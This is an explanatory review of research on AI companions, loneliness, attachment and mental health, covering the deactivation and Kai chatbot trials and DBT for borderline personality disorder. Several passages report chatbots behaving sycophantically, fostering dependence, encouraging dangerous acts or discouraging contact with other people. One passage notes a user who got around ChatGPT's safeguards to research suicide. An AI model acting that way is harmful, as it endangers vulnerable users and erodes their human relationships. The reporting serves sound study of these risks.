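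The same group then tried to establish the order of events. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the service. Most people who were heavy users at the start remained so, and over the year they came to use chatbots more for company and to confide in them more than lighter users did. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

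Zhang and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being, mainly through less contact with people. Heavier chatbot use at the start had no detectable direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end. The connections are mostly between answers to the second survey. People who were chatting more intensively then were spending less time with others in person (coefficient −0.17, where 0 means no link), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

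Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen since the first. A user's friends may have moved away before the long chats began. The proposed effect is also small. One standard deviation more chatting is associated with about 0.02 standard deviations less well-being through lost human contact. More than 60% of the original users didn't answer the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could only use what they knew about the people who left.

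### Two weeks without AI

Another way around the problem is to randomly assign people who already use AI to give it up for a longer or shorter time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

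The next table gives the extra change in the 14-day group compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
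| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | −0.16 | Yes |

People without AI saw others more often and felt a little less lonely. The effect on loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations, half of what researchers conventionally call small. That would be one point on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, assuming a standard deviation of 10. Mood and general well-being didn't change detectably.

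These people mostly didn't use ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. If AI use was making them lonelier, it is very unlikely that it did so by serving as a substitute friend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people lose occasions to ask each other for help. For example, someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT doesn't call the aunt who makes the dish, and so misses hearing her news. If this explanation is right, the relevant kind of consistency is constant availability. Even an assistant with no personality could replace the call to the aunt, because it answers at once and asking it doesn't impose on anyone.

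The participants' own accounts give this idea some support. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned asking people for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned free time or fewer distractions, which suggests that some of the benefit came from spending less time on a device. Another 42% reported little or no change.

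The drop in loneliness did not depend on how much people used AI each day. This fits poorly with the explanation that AI displaces requests for help, because the heaviest daily users should then benefit most from giving it up. The drop was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI gradually becomes part of a person's routines. They may be right, but people who signed up early probably differ from those who joined later in other ways too.

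The follow-up is also puzzling. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, there was no significant difference between the groups. If people had gone back to relying on ChatGPT, they should again have had fewer reasons to contact other people, and the gap in loneliness should have shrunk. Instead, it was, if anything, larger. Perhaps they had picked up new habits, like calling relatives. Or perhaps two weeks of abstinence had convinced them that they were living differently, and this affected how they answered the loneliness questions. Everyone knew which group they were in, and those who completed the full 14 days earned an $80 bonus.

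Dropout was also uneven, with about 86% of the 14-day group completing the experiment's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were the ones with busy social lives, those who stayed would look lonelier than the full group had been. The researchers got similar results when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave, which makes this concern smaller but not negligible.

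The trial is a poor guide to AI companions. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who couldn't bear two weeks without a companion presumably declined. Participants also must have had someone to turn to, since they saw people more often within days.

### Do the isolated lose most?

Three researchers in Singapore, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026 that whether AI companions help or harm depends on who is using them. As SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarizes their argument, people with plenty of friends get a practice partner, while isolated people get a replacement for the friends they lack. Zhang Qiyang warned that AI companions could leave "those who most need human support the most exposed to harm".

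The Stanford survey of Character.AI users fits this well, since heavy use went with low well-being mainly among people with small social networks. But reverse causation is also most likely in this group, because people with no friends to call during a bad month may chat with an AI instead. Heavy use would then be a sign of trouble among isolated people, while well-connected people who use the app heavily would often just enjoy it.

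By contrast, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou found that older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. The difference was largest among people with the fewest friends and relatives to rely on. On a three-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale, which normally runs from 3 to 9, users scored 1.6 points lower than non-users at the lower quartile of connectedness (the point below which a quarter of people fall) and 0.7 points lower at the upper quartile.

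The 1.6-point gap, on a scale from 3 to 9, is far larger than any effect in the randomized trials. Much of it probably reflects who takes up AI companionship at 70, so it doesn't show how large any benefit is. Chen and colleagues adjusted for health, household and digital circumstances, but curiosity and energy are harder to adjust for. The pattern across levels of connectedness could also come partly from the scale. Well-connected people who don't use AI may already score close to 3, which leaves little room for AI users to score lower.

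The two surveys compare different groups, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users, whereas everyone in the Stanford survey was a user, so the comparison was between heavy and light users. When Chen and colleagues looked only at users, they too found that those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even at the same frequency of use. An isolated widow may be better off with some AI company than with none, but still be worse off if she can't cope when the app is down. Both surveys are consistent with this, though neither can establish it.

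There is little randomized evidence on this question. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that assigning people to have personal conversations with a chatbot slightly reduced human contact among those who had little to begin with, as the Singapore argument would predict. That was one of many comparisons, and they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions in the revised version. In a twelve-week trial, by contrast, lonelier students benefited more. However, students can feel very lonely even when they are surrounded by people, which is different from having nobody to call.

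The argument also has a weakness, because a chatbot can only replace contact that would otherwise have happened. Participants in the experiment by Zhao et al. had aunts and colleagues to ask, and they saw more people once the AI was gone. Someone with no aunt and no colleagues has little contact to lose in the short term. The danger for them is slower, because the unpleasantness of loneliness is part of what gets people to join a choir or answer an old friend's letter. If an AI eases their loneliness every evening, they may never get round to doing such things, even though that relief would probably look like a success in a four-week trial.

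It is therefore plausible that isolated people lose the most over years, but this is unproven over any period. An experiment as large as the French one could test the short-term effect, since a sample of 12,000 would include enough isolated people to compare with well-connected ones. To test the long-term effect, researchers would need to keep in touch with both groups well after the assigned conversations ended, and ask about new friends as well as old ones.

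People with unstable relationships are hard to place in this scheme because the number of people they can turn to changes. Mara would have counted her sister as someone she could confide in on the day before the cancelled dinner, but not a day later. Measures of network size or hours spent together would classify her as well connected in one survey and isolated in the next. Whether she talks to the chatbot or to her sister matters most between those surveys, when she could still apologize.

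## Students with insecure attachment: a twelve-week trial

Mara has people to talk to but doesn't trust them to stay. Attachment scales measure that kind of trust more directly than a count of friends does. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) tested whether insecurely attached people benefit more from a chatbot than others do. They randomly assigned 977 Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, 12 weeks of group therapy, or a waitlist. This is one of the longer trials of its kind. The student chatbot trials reviewed in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* lasted between about 7 days and 16 weeks.

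All the students scored above a cut-off for anxiety or depression, and none were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The researchers excluded anyone who was psychotic, acutely suicidal or severely ill, so the results may not apply to people with the most serious problems.

Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. Students first answer questions about their mood and difficulties, and Kai then draws up a plan of exercises. It sends a supportive prompt in the morning and helps the student look back over the day in the evening. At other times, students can do a breathing exercise, practice questioning an anxious thought, write in a journal or just talk. Much of the material comes from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test gloomy or frightening thoughts against the evidence. Kai is always available and remembers earlier conversations, which gives students some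 continuity.

An algorithm screens every message for signs of acute distress, such as suicidal thoughts, and supplies a crisis hotline number when it finds them. Licensed clinicians review the flagged conversations and can contact the student. Kai also includes a program of exercises, which Replika and ChatGPT did not have in the earlier trials, so good results with Kai can't be credited to friendly conversation alone.

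The therapy groups had about 20 students each and met for 90 minutes a week with a clinical psychologist. They covered similar techniques and also practiced assertive communication.

### A small improvement and a larger difference

The table gives average scores at the start, after 12 weeks, and three months after that.

| Questionnaire | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21, lower is better) | 7.2 → 6.3 → 6.2 | 7.5 → 8.7 → 8.5 | 7.5 → 8.7 → 8.8 |
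| Depression (0–27, lower is better) | 7.6 → 6.7 → 6.5 | 8.2 → 7.9 → 8.0 | 7.9 → 8.9 → 8.8 |
| Well-being (0–100, higher is better) | 54.9 → 61.4 → 61.0 | 52.4 → 53.1 → 53.0 | 53.0 → 50.4 → 49.3 |

Students who used Kai improved only a little over the 12 weeks, by 0.20 standard deviations on anxiety, 0.19 on depression and 0.38 on well-being. The differences between Kai and the waitlist were larger, roughly 0.4 for both anxiety and depression and 0.6 for well-being, because the waitlisted students got worse. Of the 2.1-point difference in anxiety, 0.9 points came from Kai users improving and 1.2 from waitlisted students getting worse.

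It isn't clear which figure to believe. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports Shoshani's comment that the trial took place during a prolonged period of national stress. If that stress would also have made the Kai group more anxious without Kai, then Kai prevented a deterioration and its effect was the full 2.1 points. But the waitlisted students had asked for help and been told to wait, which may have upset them. In that case, waiting caused some of the difference.

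Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety, but anxiety rose as much in the therapy groups, which were large at twenty people, as it did on the waitlist. So we can't tell much from this comparison about how Kai would do against a therapist whose treatment worked. On depression, group therapy helped more than waiting, and Kai's small lead over it didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

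Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it isn't clear whether people felt less anxious or depressed. Another trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, used the same anxiety questionnaire and describes drops of 3.6 to 4.0 points as approaching or meeting the smallest change that matters clinically. Kai's 2.1 points fall well short of that threshold.

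The students who started out most anxious may have changed more than the average, though. Of the 92 Kai users who began above the clinical cut-off for anxiety, 56.5% were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 7.3% on the waitlist. Some of those Kai users may only have gone from 10 to 9. The waitlist figure is also strangely low, since some high scorers usually drift back down without treatment. On the post-traumatic stress questionnaire, where Kai made no difference, more than half of the waitlisted students above the cut-off dropped below it.

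Three months after the program ended, 629 of the 977 students (64.4%) answered the last survey, and Kai's advantage over the waitlist was about as large as before. All three groups lost a similar share of students, which is reassuring, although those who left the Kai group may have been the ones it helped least. Kai's guided exercises stayed available throughout the study, so the follow-up doesn't test what happens when people lose access. Improvement that lasted without access would suggest that students had learned something instead of just being soothed.

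### Who ran the trial

Shoshani is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind Kai, according to Dolan and HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. The university's press release, *Therapy at your fingertips*, describes the study as a collaboration with the platform. The investigators funded the trial themselves, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025).

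A research assistant with no connection to the company randomly assigned the students to groups, and the analysts didn't know which group was which. But the students knew which group they were in, and they rated every outcome themselves. The results could still be right, but a team with no stake in Kai should repeat the trial.

The paper calls the trial preregistered, which is slightly generous because data collection began on April 10, 2025, and registration followed on May 12. The delay matters less than it could, since no student could have finished the 12 weeks before July, and the predictions about attachment were registered before the results they concerned.

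An earlier paper on the trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, analyzed 995 students, 18 more than the later one. Both papers reported nearly the same effects, so the difference can't have changed the results much.

### How attachment changed the benefit

Before the trial, the students answered questions about loneliness, support from other people, attachment anxiety (fear of abandonment) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness). Shoshani and colleagues then tested whether each of these traits was a moderator, meaning that it made Kai's effect larger or smaller. They predicted each student's change in anxiety from the assigned group, the trait, and the product of the two. If the product improves the prediction, Kai's effect depends on the trait. They could then estimate the effect separately for students who scored low and high on the trait.

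| Trait | Drop in anxiety due to Kai when the trait is low | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1.14 points | 2.92 points |
| Attachment anxiety | 1.55 | 2.60 |
| Attachment avoidance | 1.99 | 2.41 |
| Social support | 2.65 | 2.11 |

Kai helped the secure students too, but it helped the insecure ones more. The result is fairly solid for loneliness and attachment anxiety. For avoidance, the gap is less than half a point on a 21-point scale and barely significant (p = 0.04), in an analysis that tested four traits against five outcomes. Neither that result nor the one for social support would pass the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the trial used for its main comparisons. Attachment didn't detectably change Kai's effect on depression or well-being.

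Differences in starting symptoms could also explain this pattern. Insecure and lonely students felt worse at the start, and people with more symptoms have more room to improve. Among Kai users, neither attachment nor loneliness clearly predicted outcomes after accounting for starting symptoms. So Kai may suit insecurely attached people especially well, or it may do more for anxious people, many of whom are insecurely attached.

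The researchers expected that securely attached students might benefit more from human help, but attachment made no detectable difference to who benefited from group therapy.

### Writing more, improving more

Insecurely attached students also used Kai more, whether they were anxious or avoidant. The paper gives detailed figures only for loneliness. The 51 loneliest Kai users wrote about 2,490 words a week, compared with 1,217 for the 71 least lonely. The paper also reports that the loneliest spent twice as long with Kai, 124 minutes a week compared with 61, but this isn't separate evidence, because all its time estimates equal the word count divided by 20.

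Shoshani and colleagues then asked whether heavier use explained the larger benefit. They combined loneliness, low support and both kinds of insecurity into one measure of relational vulnerability. More vulnerable students sent more messages (a standardized link of 0.41, where 0 means no link), and students who sent more messages ended up less anxious (−0.44). Multiplying the two gives −0.18, which is most of the total link of −0.22 between vulnerability and change in anxiety. With the number of messages in the model, the direct link was only −0.02, a pattern statisticians call full mediation.

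Taken at face value, the result means that insecure students did better because they wrote more, and that a secure student who wrote as much would have done equally well.

But nobody randomly assigned students to write more or less. Students will keep writing if they find that Kai helps and stop if it doesn't, as 39% had by week 12, so improvement would be causing the messages. Starting symptoms don't explain the whole link, because among students who began equally anxious, every 100 extra messages went with about one point less anxiety at the end. Differences in motivation might explain it, however. The researchers urge caution because they hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

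People who wrote more in this trial ended up less anxious, while people who chatted longer in the month-long ChatGPT trial ended up lonelier. Neither correlation proves that heavier use caused the outcome. Kai already sends automatic reminders, so the researchers could send twice as many to a random half of users and see whether the extra messages reduce anxiety.

### Missing: friends, partners, parents

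The trial was about relationships but collected very little data on them. The published outcomes are anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress, life satisfaction and well-being. The life-satisfaction questionnaire includes a question about friendships and one about family, but the paper reports only the total score. The trial did not test social skills or measure time spent with others, so a student who felt calmer because she had stopped seeing her friends would have counted as a success.

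Some of the missing evidence may already exist. The trial's protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), lists loneliness, social support and attachment among the measures to be collected at the start and after three months. The paper uses only the first round, to sort students into low and high groups. The second round could show whether Kai users felt less lonely, better supported by other people or more secure in their attachment after 12 weeks.

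One registered outcome, the inclination to seek therapy, does bear on substitution. The researchers predicted that it would fall among Kai users, and Dolan reports that it did. Students who needed a therapist may have settled for a chatbot, which would be a worrying kind of substitution. They may also have been recovering and so had less reason to see a therapist, an explanation the protocol includes as a separate hypothesis.

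Shoshani hopes Kai will help people reconnect with others instead of replacing those relationships. She described it to HCPLive as a "transitional bridge" that steadies people enough to do so. The program includes prompts about the people in a student's life, but the trial provides no evidence that it helped any student reconnect with others.

### Safe haven and secure base

Shoshani is hoping for what attachment theory calls a secure base, a source of safety from which someone can venture out to other things and other people. A toddler in a playground has one when he wanders off to the slide because his mother is on the bench. If he falls and runs back to her for comfort, she is also what the theory calls a safe haven.

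These are two of the four established markers of an attachment relationship. The other two are proximity maintenance, or wanting to stay close, and separation distress. De Freitas argues that relationships with AI companions show all four, and that the companions are "hyper attachment objects", which attract unusually strong attachment because they combine features that are rarely found together. In his comparison, AI companions appear to respond, empathize and validate as people do, and to be available without judging, as pets are. People judge and aren't always available, and pets can't tell anyone that a feeling makes sense.

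The evidence that users feel close to AI companions is decent. In one survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships, so the strong bond is probably limited to companion apps or to the people who choose them.

On separation distress, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology they were asked about, but less than the loss of a pet. This is a problem for the "hyper" part of the argument, because pets lack two of the seven features on De Freitas's list. Perhaps physical presence matters more than the list allows.

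The relief from loneliness after a chat with Jessie is evidence of a safe haven. So is a survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 30 of whom volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can verify these accounts, but they are hard to dismiss.

A secure base is the only one of the four markers that requires anything to happen away from the AI, and De Freitas acknowledges that it has the weakest support. He cites three findings. In a six-week trial he co-authored, students with a wellness app felt more connected to their university than students without it. The other two findings are that some teenagers practice social interactions with AI companions, and that users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives. Only the trial compared randomly assigned groups, and feeling connected to a university is quite different from reconciling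 with a sister.

Other evidence points the other way. The French experiment found that daily personal conversations with AI reduced the time people spent with friends and family. *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which AI companions improved users' mental health but may have damaged their relationships. One would expect this if AI companions act as a safe haven, where people return for comfort, but not as a secure base, which gives them the confidence to venture out again.

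Comfort doesn't always lead to exploration, so a good parent also encourages a child to explore. After the boy has spent a minute on her lap, his mother tells him that the slide isn't so bad and that his friend is waiting. A chatbot could similarly ask Mara, once she has calmed down, what she would like to say to her sister. Constant availability and patience are enough for a safe haven, but a secure base probably also needs gentle encouragement to explore. An app that earns money from long conversations has little reason to provide that encouragement.

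### Engagement or dependence

People high in attachment anxiety are the most likely to stay out of human relationships, because an AI companion can always offer more reassurance. In *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, Wu, Liew and Dorahy studied how attachment anxiety relates to people's intention to use AI counseling. Shoshani and colleagues cite work showing that more anxious people have stronger intentions to use such systems.

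Several surveys link anxious attachment to dependence on AI. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* covers a study by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang, who attribute part of the link to emotional attachment to the AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a study in which anxious attachment moderated emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

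*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that people tended to be more dependent on a companion the more it met their psychological needs, and that this association was stronger among people who fear abandonment. The indirect association with dependence, through satisfied needs, was 0.128 among those low in attachment anxiety and 0.223 among those high in it. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a companion that meets anxiously attached people's needs may be harder for them to do without.

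Avoidant students wrote more than others in the Kai trial. This was unexpected, because avoidant people tend to keep their distance from others, and some earlier research found that they do the same with chatbots. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that anonymity made writing easier and that these students already wanted help. In a theoretical review, *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani (2025) expect both kinds of insecurity to increase the risk of dependence, especially among isolated people. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) notes that little research has compared students with different attachment styles.

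The surveys and the trial may have recorded the same behavior under different names, which would explain why their findings seem to conflict on whether AI is good for anxiously attached people. If someone who fears abandonment writes to a chatbot every night, that counts as engagement in the trial and dependence in the surveys. The trial didn't measure dependence, and the surveys can't show that the chatbot caused it.

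Suppose two students each send Kai 40 messages a week. One does a breathing exercise before seminars and rehearses how to tell her boyfriend that she felt ignored. The other asks every night whether her boyfriend's short reply means he is leaving. The trial's analysis would count them as equally engaged, and both might report less anxiety in week 12. But their boyfriends would certainly see different behavior, and the two students would probably differ a month after losing access to Kai. Of the 329 students assigned to Kai, 124 were married or in a relationship, so the researchers could have asked their partners whether the couple quarreled less than before.

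## Borderline personality disorder: what therapists expect of a tireless helper

People with borderline personality disorder tend to have intense feelings about others and to change their minds about them quickly. A new friend can seem like the first person who has ever understood them and then, after one unanswered message, like someone who never cared. Clinicians call the first attitude idealization and the second devaluation. The disorder also involves rapid mood changes, an unstable sense of self, frantic efforts to avoid being abandoned, and a high risk of self-harm and suicide.

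Fear of abandonment can underlie anger as well as clinging. Molyneux, Broadbear and colleagues (2026), in *Someone catching me when I'm falling*, interviewed six couples in which the woman had the disorder. One of the women, Donna, said that when she is furious with her partner and wants to leave him, she is really afraid that he will leave her. Another, Lisa, used to ask her partner repeatedly whether he still loved her. The men described huge reactions to things they considered small.

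Molyneux and colleagues cite research in which about 79% of people who had recovered from the disorder were married or living with a partner, compared with 39% of those who hadn't recovered. A stable relationship may help people recover, or recovery may make it easier to keep a partner. Either way, a chatbot that never gets angry and never leaves sounds like a promising companion for someone like Lisa, though the way therapists treat the disorder gives them mixed feelings about the idea.

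### How dialectical behavior therapy works

Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) is an established treatment that the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people with borderline personality disorder and long-term suicidal behavior. It assumes that many of their difficulties arise because they never learned certain skills. Patients see a therapist individually and attend a skills group with homework. They can also phone their therapist for coaching between sessions. The therapists meet as a team to support each other.

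The group teaches four sets of skills. Mindfulness means noticing what is happening without immediately reacting to it. Distress tolerance means getting through a crisis without making it worse. Emotion regulation means understanding and changing feelings. Interpersonal effectiveness includes asking for help or saying no without wrecking the relationship.

"Dialectical" refers to the balance between acceptance and change. The therapist validates the patient's reactions in light of her history and situation, but pushes her to behave differently. The therapist also tries to reinforce skillful behavior and avoid rewarding harmful behavior.

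Liljedahl and colleagues give an example of telephone coaching in which a patient who has just received a bad exam grade calls with a strong urge to harm herself. The therapist first acknowledges how hard she worked and how anxious she now is about failing the course. The therapist and patient then make a specific plan for the rest of the evening and, if the risk is high enough, the therapist helps her put dangerous items out of reach. The call lets her use a skill when she needs it, which a scheduled session can't offer.

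Telephone coaching is also one of the hardest parts of DBT to provide, and many programs leave it out, often because of the burden on therapists. An AI is an obvious candidate to provide it because it is available all night.

### The same call in March and in June

Suppose the student with the bad grade first calls in March, when she can't yet get through such an urge alone. Calling is a skill at that point, and the therapist should reward it. By June, she has learned several ways to cope, but she still calls after every disappointment and describes her distress in the same words. She now wants to hear again that nothing terrible will happen, rather than to be coached.

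The student's call in June is a safety behavior, an action that relieves anxiety at once but keeps the person from learning that the feared outcome is unlikely. If the therapist repeats the soothing answer from March, the student will feel better tonight and be more likely to call tomorrow. A brief, friendly question about which skill she is going to try might be better.

DBT therapists therefore consider a behavior's function, or what it achieves for the patient in that situation, as well as its outward form. To judge the function, they need to know how often she calls, what she can now do and what she wants in the long run.

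This complicates the idea that a good AI should respond similarly to similar situations. The two calls are similar only on the surface. The therapist's goal in both March and June is for the student to cope and have a life she wants, and meeting that goal requires a different answer each time. A chatbot that gave the same warm answer to both calls would be consistent in its manner, but at some point between the two calls that answer would stop helping her.

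### Seventeen psychologists and an imaginary AI

Liljedahl and colleagues interviewed 17 Swedish psychologists with at least a year's experience of DBT about how an AI agent might fit into the treatment. They asked the psychologists to imagine an agent instead of testing one, partly because any real model would soon be out of date. The researchers knew of no earlier studies of such agents in borderline personality disorder or in DBT.

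The interviews took place in the first half of 2025, and four of the psychologists had never used a conversational AI. The psychologists know these patients well, so their predictions are informed, but the interviews can't show how an AI would affect the patients. The lead author, Niklas Liljedahl, is a DBT psychologist who is also developing a noncommercial prototype, so he had reasons to take both the hopes and the worries seriously.

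The first of the study's three themes, "Who Are We in Therapy?", concerns the AI's role. The psychologists variously imagined it as a tool, an assistant, a team member, a supervisor and a rival. One worried about a patient who chats with it for hours a day, which no therapist can match. A patient prone to idealization might come to see the AI as more than a supplement, believing that it truly understands them and feeling disappointed by the therapist. Some suggested introducing the AI only after the patient and therapist had built trust.

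The second theme, "The Stoic Helper", covers the therapists' hopes for AI. It could answer at night, explain a skill for the tenth time without getting tired, and help with homework that the patient had nodded along to in the group but not understood. One psychologist thought it could help very socially anxious patients start connecting with other people. Another pointed out that many patients don't call because they don't want to bother their therapist.

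In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. The most common reason for using one was not wanting to burden or worry another person, which 62% gave. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many had someone and chose not to bother them.

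A patient who believes she is a burden can get help from an AI at midnight, which may matter a great deal that night. But this doesn't change her belief, because she doesn't find out that her therapist or her brother would have been glad she called. Psychologists regard the belief that others would be better off without you as a contributor to suicidal desire, so it would be bad to leave it in place.

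The third theme, "The Well-Intended Accommodator", is about help that keeps the problem going. One psychologist feared that an AI would be too good at "validating the invalid", such as a patient's conviction that she can't cope. Another asked what happens when a patient loses an AI she has used as an extra part of herself.

Liljedahl and colleagues call the underlying difficulty "AI functional ambiguity". The same reply can support change in one situation and accommodate the problem in another, and nobody can reliably tell which is happening. When this is unclear, a therapist can hold back, but a chatbot will probably lean toward agreement because language models tend to be sycophantic.

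This difficulty may not be permanent or peculiar to AI. Therapists misjudge calls too, and Liljedahl and colleagues note that patients can also become unhealthily dependent on a therapist, which the psychologists who worried about dependence on AI didn't mention. Some of the relevant information is even easier for a machine to get. A chatbot with a good memory could detect that a patient has asked the same question eleven nights in a row and ask her what she wants from the answer. Alexis Thomas, who treats obsessive-compulsive disorder in Pittsburgh, told Public Source that she gives her patients a similar test, asking whether they are trying to learn something or to feel certain.

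Other information never reaches the chat. The AI won't know that the patient seemed calm while she typed, or that her boyfriend tells the story differently. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a Korean psychiatrist describes a patient who arrived furious because ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis from the attending doctor's. The doctor turned out to be right. The patient had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they were willing to acknowledge.

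Patients may want less accommodation than chatbots give them. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate what they wanted from a chatbot on a five-point scale. Respectful pushback averaged 4.21 and emotional warmth 3.99. However, people may want pushback less when they are upset in the middle of the night than when they are answering a survey.

### What has happened to real patients

There still appears to be no trial of a conversational AI in people with borderline personality disorder. Older digital programs, most of them based on DBT or cognitive behavioral therapy, reduced suicidal thoughts but not the overall severity of the disorder, according to a meta-analysis that Liljedahl and colleagues cite.

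The closest recent trial involved healthier people. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 45 university students in China to 30 days with a chatbot designed around DBT, a general chatbot, or ordinary web pages. All three groups had the same mindfulness lessons. The DBT chatbot also created practice situations for each student and gave feedback on how they applied the skill.

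Changes in difficulties with emotion regulation didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with only 42 students finishing, the trial could have missed a small or moderate difference. The DBT chatbot did seem to keep students practicing. They met the weekly target 71% of the time, compared with 42% with the general chatbot and 53% with the web pages. But Ye and colleagues had excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts or fairly severe depression, and the lessons didn't cover relationships, so the trial provides little evidence about the student who calls after a bad grade.

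General chatbots can at least recommend the right treatment. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described a case of borderline personality disorder to 41 language models, which recommended DBT in 98.5% of their answers to general questions and questions about therapy. No other treatment in the study, for any condition, was recommended at such a high rate. But recommending DBT is much easier than doing it, because the coaching differs from patient to patient.

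Data from a German outpatient clinic give little support to the hope that AI could take over crisis calls. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) found that 121 of 197 patients who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health had used one in a personal crisis. Two-thirds of those 121 said it hadn't helped. The patients had a range of diagnoses and decided for themselves what counted as a crisis. They used ordinary chatbots, which don't have a therapist's plan to follow.

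People at higher risk may also encounter more harmful behavior from chatbots while getting the same comfort. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit from chatbots as other respondents. But they relied on chatbots more (d = 0.47) and had more often encountered harmful behavior, such as a chatbot encouraging something dangerous or discouraging them from talking to other people (d = 0.57). They may have brought up more dangerous subjects, which gave the chatbot more chances to respond badly. Heavier use doesn't seem to explain the difference, since people who used AI more often didn't report more of this behavior.

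A Korean study by Kim and colleagues shows how much outcomes can differ between patients. It analyzed written answers from 311 psychiatrists and trainees about AI in their practice. One respondent had a patient who had hardly ever told anyone what they were thinking. After using a chatbot, the patient became more open in treatment and reported trying out new behavior toward other people with its help. If the report is accurate, this is an example of skill transfer. Another patient asked ChatGPT to help organize their emotions and told it not to comfort them, and their symptoms improved.

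Other psychiatrists described patients who spent most of the day talking to a chatbot, or who said it understood them better than their family. One noticed that a patient's conversations with ChatGPT grew longer with every relapse. The chats may have made the patient worse, or the patient may have turned to ChatGPT when already getting worse. Kim and colleagues sum up the psychiatrists' view of AI as "standardized and tireless, but relationally thin". The answers cover all psychiatric disorders and can't show how common either outcome is.

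Two published accounts concern people with borderline personality disorder. In the Daily Herald's *Chatbot meets therapy couch*, the psychologist Sarah Gundle describes a patient who used a chatbot he called Chatty alongside his sessions with her. Over a few years he went from isolating himself to making friends, volunteering and getting back in touch with relatives he had cut off. Gundle gives the chatbot some of the credit, but the patient was in therapy the whole time.

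Jeremy Carter told Public Source that ChatGPT had helped him back away from suicide several times. He also said that in his darkest periods he had got around its safeguards to research an attempt. He fired a therapist who told him to stop using chatbots. This resembles the rivalry the Swedish psychologist feared, but Carter then found another therapist who accepted his use of AI, so the chatbot didn't replace therapy altogether.

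### Can a partner who never quarrels teach someone to make up?

Psychotherapists call a strain in a relationship a rupture and mending it a repair. For example, a patient decides that her therapist was cold last week and skips a session. When she returns, the therapist asks what happened and admits having been distracted, and they carry on. This gives someone who expects every quarrel to end a relationship evidence that it needn't. Researchers have generally found that patients do better when ruptures are repaired, although this may be partly because patients who are doing well are easier to make up with.

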